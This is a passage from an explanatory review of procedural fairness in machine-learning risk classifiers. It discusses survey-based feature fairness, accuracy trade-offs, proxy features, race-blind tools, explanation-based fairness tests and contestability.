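| Stop-and-frisk, 30 features | 6 of 21 | 0.006 |

A shortfall of 0.001 means an accuracy of 64.9% when the designer asked for 65%. The designer can fix this by raising the accuracy floor slightly and rerunning the search. The authors still suggest that setting a limit on unfairness may be better in practice, especially with many features.

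On the ProPublica data, accuracy rises unevenly as the designer accepts feature sets that more people object to. A limit just above zero allows the number of prior offences, which improves accuracy sharply. Raising the limit further adds the charge and juvenile felonies but improves accuracy only slowly. At a limit of 0.55, the search drops those two features and pairs prior offences with age. Accuracy jumps again at that point, then barely rises at higher limits.

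Relaxing the limit can remove features as well as add them. If a court raised its limit from 0.5 to 0.55, its classifier would stop using the current charge, which most people find fair, and start using age, which most do not. People who object to age may also object to other features, but anyone who objects only to the charge still counts toward the limit. When 55% of respondents are allowed to object, age adds more accuracy than the features it replaces. A designer who wants a majority of respondents to accept every feature therefore cannot get the second jump in accuracy.

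### The cost in accuracy

In the 2016 study, the most accurate of the 512 classifiers for the ProPublica data was right 68.1% of the time. It used age, sex, race, prior offences, juvenile misdemeanours and other juvenile offences, and had a process fairness of 0.12. The score rose only to 0.34 when the study also counted people who would accept a feature because it helps accuracy. A classifier that used prior offences alone was right 63.0% of the time and scored 0.95. With no features, accuracy was 55.6%.

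Prior offences alone thus account for about three-fifths of the improvement over a classifier with no information about the defendant. The remaining five percentage points mean about 50 more wrong predictions per 1,000 defendants. Most of that loss comes from excluding age, sex and race, since the best classifier without those three features was 64.5% accurate.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They contrast this with earlier work on fair outcomes, in which researchers had often equalised results between groups with very little loss of accuracy. Those researchers could keep every informative feature and adjust how the classifier used it, whereas a limit on process fairness can force the designer to drop a feature altogether. However, the conclusion applies to the features in these datasets, and a court that collected a new feature that was both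 informative and widely accepted might lose less accuracy.

### Fair inputs and fair outcomes

The authors also checked whether classifiers with acceptable inputs make fairer mistakes. Their measure of unfair outcomes is the same disparity as before, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white people plus the gap in false negative rates. It lies between 0, when both rates are equal across the groups, and 2. Gaps of 12 and 11 percentage points, for example, give 0.23, which is the figure for the most accurate ProPublica classifier. (The measure puts black, Hispanic and other non-white defendants in one group, so it can't register differences among them.)

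On both datasets, classifiers with high process fairness also had high outcome fairness, but those with low process fairness ranged from very fair outcomes to very unfair ones. The authors count the most accurate ProPublica classifier, which had low process fairness, among those with fair outcomes. A designer who controls only outcomes may therefore end up with inputs that most people reject, while a fairly strict limit on process unfairness would also have produced fair outcomes on these datasets.

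The authors' explanation is that the features people accepted carried little information about race or other very sensitive features, so a classifier restricted to them had little basis for treating the groups differently. They warn that the link need not hold elsewhere, because a feature that people find fair can still be closely related to race. (The next section works through such a case.)

The ProPublica evidence is also narrower than it might seem from the 512 classifiers. Only 44% of respondents in 2016 accepted the use of age, and fewer accepted sex or race, so no classifier that used any of the three could score above 0.44. Only 64 of the 512 feature sets leave out all three, so every classifier with a high score takes its features from the same six, which concern charges and criminal records. The result is therefore a finding about those six features. The stop-and-frisk data are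 a useful second case, but they also come from American criminal justice.

Later studies have found a similar link using a different measure of process. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use software to estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, then compare those contributions between similar members of two groups. On nine datasets, their methods for making the process fairer also made outcomes fairer, with a slight loss of performance. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) adds that a biased dataset and an unfair model together make outcomes less fair when their biases are in the same direction. Both studies define a fair process as one that treats groups alike, which makes the link with fair outcomes less surprising. Neither tests whether using features that people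 accept leads to fair outcomes.

### A statistical penalty in place of a survey

Choosing features for fairness doesn't require a survey. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, replace people's judgements with a penalty that a computer can calculate from the data. Their method judges each candidate feature by how much it would improve

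$$\text{accuracy} - \text{weight} \times \text{unfairness}$$

Unfairness here is one of six common statistical measures of how differently a classifier treats groups. The designer chooses the weight it is multiplied by before it is subtracted from accuracy. Suppose a feature would raise accuracy by 0.03 and unfairness by 0.02. Adding it improves the total by 0.01 if the weight is 1 but lowers the total by 0.01 if the weight is 2, in which case the method leaves the feature out.

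Belitz and colleagues tried five weights from 0 to 4 on four datasets, one of them simulated, with three kinds of classifier. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In most combinations, a higher weight made the classifier less unfair, and the method less often selected sensitive features and features that caused unfairness. Accuracy also fell, generally in proportion to the drop in unfairness. In the few combinations where unfairness started low, neither unfairness nor accuracy changed.

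A limit of 0.3 rules out a classifier that 40% of people object to, however accurate it is. If the designer uses a penalty instead, a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh any amount of unfairness, so the designer can't know in advance how unfair the result will be.

The method of Belitz and colleagues is much easier to apply to a new dataset because it needs no survey. They call it procedurally fair, but it measures unfairness in the classifier's results, which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues would class as a matter of outcome fairness. It would penalise using the criminal record of a defendant's father only if doing so made the results less equal between groups, so it would not account for the objection that using the record is unfair whatever the results.

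## What judging the inputs leaves out

### Accepted features that act as proxies

On the two datasets that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues studied, classifiers with widely accepted inputs also made mistakes at roughly equal rates across groups. But a classifier can have accepted inputs and still make unequal mistakes. In an invented case, a court's classifier uses one feature, the number of prior arrests, which 95% of respondents consider fair. The court applies it to two groups of 100 defendants each, and 40 people in each group go on to reoffend.

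| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Others flagged | 12 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| False negative rate | 25% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 50% |

The false positive rates differ by 0.30 and the false negative rates by 0.10, for a total of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for the most accurate ProPublica classifier, which used race as an input. Process fairness is still 0.95, although the classifier wrongly flags half of the people in group B who would not have reoffended.

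This could happen if police patrolled group B's neighbourhoods more heavily, so that people there had arrest records for things that went unnoticed elsewhere. Arrests would then be a proxy for group membership, a permitted feature that carries information about an excluded one. In the example, group B makes up 60% of the people the classifier flags and 38% of the people it doesn't. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, point out that removing every protected feature can't guarantee an end to discrimination, because the remaining features may act as proxies. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, note that several features can also act as a proxy in combination. People who judge one feature at a time could easily miss such a combination.

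Something similar happens with real data. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on three COMPAS features, each of which had a correlation with race below 0.20. The share of defendants it predicted would reoffend still differed by 18 percentage points between African-American defendants and others. Its error-rate gaps summed to about 0.30. (They didn't ask whether people accept those three features.)

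Feature-disparity fairness partly addresses this objection. In the invented case, prior arrests widen the gap between groups, so the measure counts only people who would accept their use despite that effect. With the 2016 survey's answers about prior offences, the score would fall from 0.95 to 0.83. But it would be 0.83 whether the error-rate gaps summed to 0.04 or 0.40, because the measure accounts for whether a feature increases disparity but not by how much.

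A better safeguard is to test the outcomes separately, for example by adding a limit on disparity to the search for features. A limit of 0.20 would rule out the classifier in the example. The court could then look for other features or set a higher cut-off for group B. To apply the higher cut-off, the court would need to know each defendant's group, and most respondents think using race is unfair.

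### When leaving a feature out does harm

Designers usually leave out race and gender to protect minorities and women, but doing so can make these groups worse off. Suppose that equal numbers of women and men have a certain criminal record, and that 30% of the women and 50% of the men reoffend. A tool that ignores gender gives them all a risk of 40%. If the court detains anyone above 35%, it will detain the women because the tool averaged their risk with the men's. Research that Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) cite in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* found that gender-blind tools do overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

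Race can work the same way. If police arrest black people for minor violations that they overlook in white people, three prior arrests indicate less risk for a black defendant than for a white one. A race-blind tool can't adjust for this difference.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used survey data on 18,000 US patients to measure the harm of leaving race out of diabetes risk estimates. They assumed that screening is worthwhile when a patient's risk exceeds 1.5%. Their race-blind model estimated a risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, but the true rate among Asian patients with that estimate was close to 2%. Overall, the model failed to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who would have been expected to benefit, and it recommended unnecessary screening for about 9% of white patients.

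Nyarko, Goel and Sommers tested whether people still prefer blind tools once they know about such costs. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 US adults, plus 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers. Each person chose between a pretrial risk tool that ignored a defendant's race (or gender) and one that used it. Of those given no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool (76% strongly and 14% slightly), and 65% preferred the gender-blind tool.

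Other respondents first read a short passage giving some experts' argument that a blind tool overestimates the risk posed by black (or female) defendants. Nyarko and colleagues scored answers from −3, a strong preference for the blind tool, to 3, a strong preference for the other tool. When the question was about race, respondents given no further information averaged about −2.2, while those who read the passage averaged close to 0. A shift that large, about two points on a six-point range, would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The shift for gender was less certain, since it would arise by chance 4.8% of the time. Computer scientists and lawyers responded to the passage much as the public did.

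The passage made two claims, that blind tools are unjust and that they misjudge people's risk. Many respondents who then chose the race-specific tool said it would predict better, and only two clearly mentioned releasing more black defendants. The effect of accuracy that the 2016 survey had already found may therefore explain some of the shift. But Nyarko and colleagues showed other respondents only how many people each tool would release. Support for the race-specific tool rose with the share of black defendants it released, though never to the level seen after the passage. So people seem to care about outcomes in their own right.

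Respondents who knew nothing about the effects of using race answered almost exactly like those who learned that fewer black defendants would be released as a result. People apparently assume that using race will hurt black defendants. This complicates feature-apriori fairness, because a low score for race may partly reflect a guess about outcomes, which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues think people are bad at predicting.

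Feature-disparity fairness doesn't solve the problem either, because it scores a feature that narrows disparity the same way as one with no effect, using people's initial answers for both. No feature can narrow disparity under the 2018 test anyway, because the test starts from a classifier with no features, whose disparity is already zero.

The authors allow for further measures, and one that credits features for narrowing disparity would be simple to define. Researchers would ask people whether each feature is fair to use if it narrows disparity, and count the answers only for features that do. To identify those features, they would have to test the effect of adding each one to a classifier that already uses others. Nyarko and colleagues suggest a similar check for policymakers, who could train a tool with and without the protected feature and use the feature only if it benefits the protected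 group. They add that it is unclear whether this is legal in the United States.

There are still reasons to leave race out by default. Nyarko and colleagues warn that allowing it could enable deliberate discrimination, and suggest demanding strong evidence for any exception. Some people also object to using race regardless of the results. When Harrison and colleagues had 502 online workers compare bail models, participants generally preferred models that ignored race, even when those models had unequal accuracy or gave unequal chances of bail. They were split when the model that used race had equal false positive rates.

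### How a model uses its inputs

Two classifiers with the same features get the same process fairness score, even if one counts youth against a defendant and the other counts it in the defendant's favour. A feature also lowers the score if people object to it but the classifier gives it no weight. Wang and colleagues therefore reject the idea that fair features make a fair process. They instead test whether a model reasons alike about similar people from different groups:

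1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and find the most similar person to each in the other group. Repeat in the other direction, for 100 pairs in all.
2. Use an explanation method called SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction for each person.
3. Test whether the two groups' explanations differ by more than chance would produce. The score is the test's p-value, and a score of 0.05 or less means the process is unfair.

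A network trained on all seven COMPAS features, including race, passed with a score of 0.62. The 2016 survey answers about race would cap its feature-apriori score at 0.21, and Wang and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the survey-based definition. But a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference among 100 pairs. It doesn't show that the model makes decisions the same way for both groups. The test also depends on finding similar pairs. On a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, a model built to be fair scored 0.53 when the pairs came from the 200 test cases and 0.71 when they came from the whole dataset.

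Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, looked for models that give similar people the same decision for different reasons. They matched each borrower with a financially similar person of the other sex who had the same true credit label, then compared the explanations for the two predictions. On the German data, three standard methods for making outcomes fairer gave about 90% of people the same decision as their match but for different reasons, compared with 68% for an ordinary model. When they penalized differing explanations during training, that share fell to 17%, and the model's chance of ranking a good borrower above a bad one fell from 0.74 to 0.69.

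That is a large improvement, but the researchers trained their model to do well on the same kind of comparison they used to test it. Two of the three standard methods also ranked borrowers little better than chance (0.51 and 0.57), so their explanations may not mean much. Matched people still differ in some ways, so their explanations can differ for legitimate reasons. The researchers make no causal claim about what would happen if a borrower's sex changed.

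Popoola and Sheppard (2026) avoid matching in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*. They explain each prediction twice, comparing the person first with the average member of one group and then with the average member of the other, and penalise the model if the explanations differ. For a model that adds up weighted features, the explanations differ mainly on features whose group averages differ. The penalty therefore discourages reliance on likely proxies, which also makes it relevant to the arrest example. In tests against six other methods, their method substantially reduced differences in explanations while keeping predictive performance competitive.

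All these measures depend on explanations, which may be wrong and are much harder to check than a list of inputs. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review research showing that developers can build discriminatory models whose SHAP explanations look fair. They conclude that explanations produced after training can't certify that a process is fair.

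The survey-based score also reflects an objection that comparisons between groups miss. A bail model that weighed school behaviour identically for black and white defendants could pass every test in this section, even though most of the online workers surveyed in 2017 thought school behaviour was unfair to use. The two kinds of measure work best together, using people's answers to decide which features a model may use and the explanations to check whether it uses them the same way for everyone.

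### Reasons, a hearing and an appeal

Even a full description of the model would leave out how the court treats the defendant. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on Tom Tyler's account of procedural justice, in which people accept decisions if they have a say, receive neutral and respectful treatment, and get reasons they can understand. Suppose two courts use the same classifier, with prior offences as its only input, but only one court lets defendants correct mistakes in their records and ask for a new decision. The classifier has the same process fairness score in both courts.

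In most of the comparisons Harrison and colleagues tested, participants preferred a human judge to either model, citing accountability, ethical reasoning and attention to the individual. But human involvement may not be enough to make a procedure seem fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* describes a study in which the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

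Contesting a decision is different from learning how to get a better one next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who says she would have repaid the loan. Telling her to raise her income doesn't help her show that the bank was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that the decision be revoked. A list of inputs provides a little of this information, since a defendant who knows that the court counted prior offences can check the record.

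In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people also need evidence about how the system behaves. In a review of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, claimants with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, while those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart acknowledges that this gap probably overstates the value of access, because the cases that reach court are not typical. Stewart also coded every case alone, and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to make such claims. Stewart proposes a right to submit altered inputs and see whether the result changes. For example, a defendant could find out whether removing a disputed conviction would lower the risk score.

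Grgić-Hlača and colleagues could reply that their measures are about inputs and don't rule out any of this. Judging inputs also has an advantage over appeals, because a court can reject an objectionable feature before it affects anyone, whereas an appeal comes after the decision and only some people are able to bring one.

### Whose judgement should count

In their lecture slides, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues distinguish a normative approach, which sets out how people ought to make fair decisions, from a descriptive one, which studies what people perceive as fair. Their surveys are descriptive. A court that uses the survey answers to restrict a classifier's features turns them into a rule, and it needs some reason why the respondents' views should bind everyone else.

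The authors do not claim that online workers are the right group to ask, and they suggest that experts could be asked. But that may not settle the matter either, because lawyers, computer scientists and the public responded so similarly to the passage about blind tools.

In 2025, *Algorithmic Fairness* raised the more basic worry that people's judgements can carry prejudice into the measure. A majority can also outvote the people a feature harms. If a minority makes up 10% of respondents and all of them object to a feature that everyone else accepts, the score is still 0.90. Even if all three black respondents in the 2016 survey had objected to a feature, its score would have fallen by at most 0.03.

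People may also treat an existing inequality as a fair starting point. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, recruited mainly through university and data science networks, to rate models for detecting cancer in patients of two races. Participants preferred a final model with equal accuracy for both races when they knew that separate models for each race worked equally well, or didn't know how well those models worked. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer to preserve the difference. The researchers see this as sensitivity to legitimate differences between groups. But a model can also be less accurate for one group because its developers collected worse data, and accepting the difference as fair would then excuse their failure.

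The case for asking the public is that someone has to choose the features, and without a survey that is usually a company or an agency, whose prejudices may be harder to see. Surveys have also revealed objections that the law does not cover, such as objections to using school behaviour or friends' criminal records. A court could treat low public approval as a reason to reconsider a feature without treating high approval as permission to use it, and anti-discrimination law would apply either way.

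Researchers could address the problem of outvoted minorities by calculating the score separately for each group and applying the limit to the lowest score. In the example with a 10% minority, the lowest score would be zero. The survey would need enough respondents from each group, and someone would have to decide which groups to count. They would also have to decide what to tell respondents, since one short passage removed most of the public's preference for race-blind tools.
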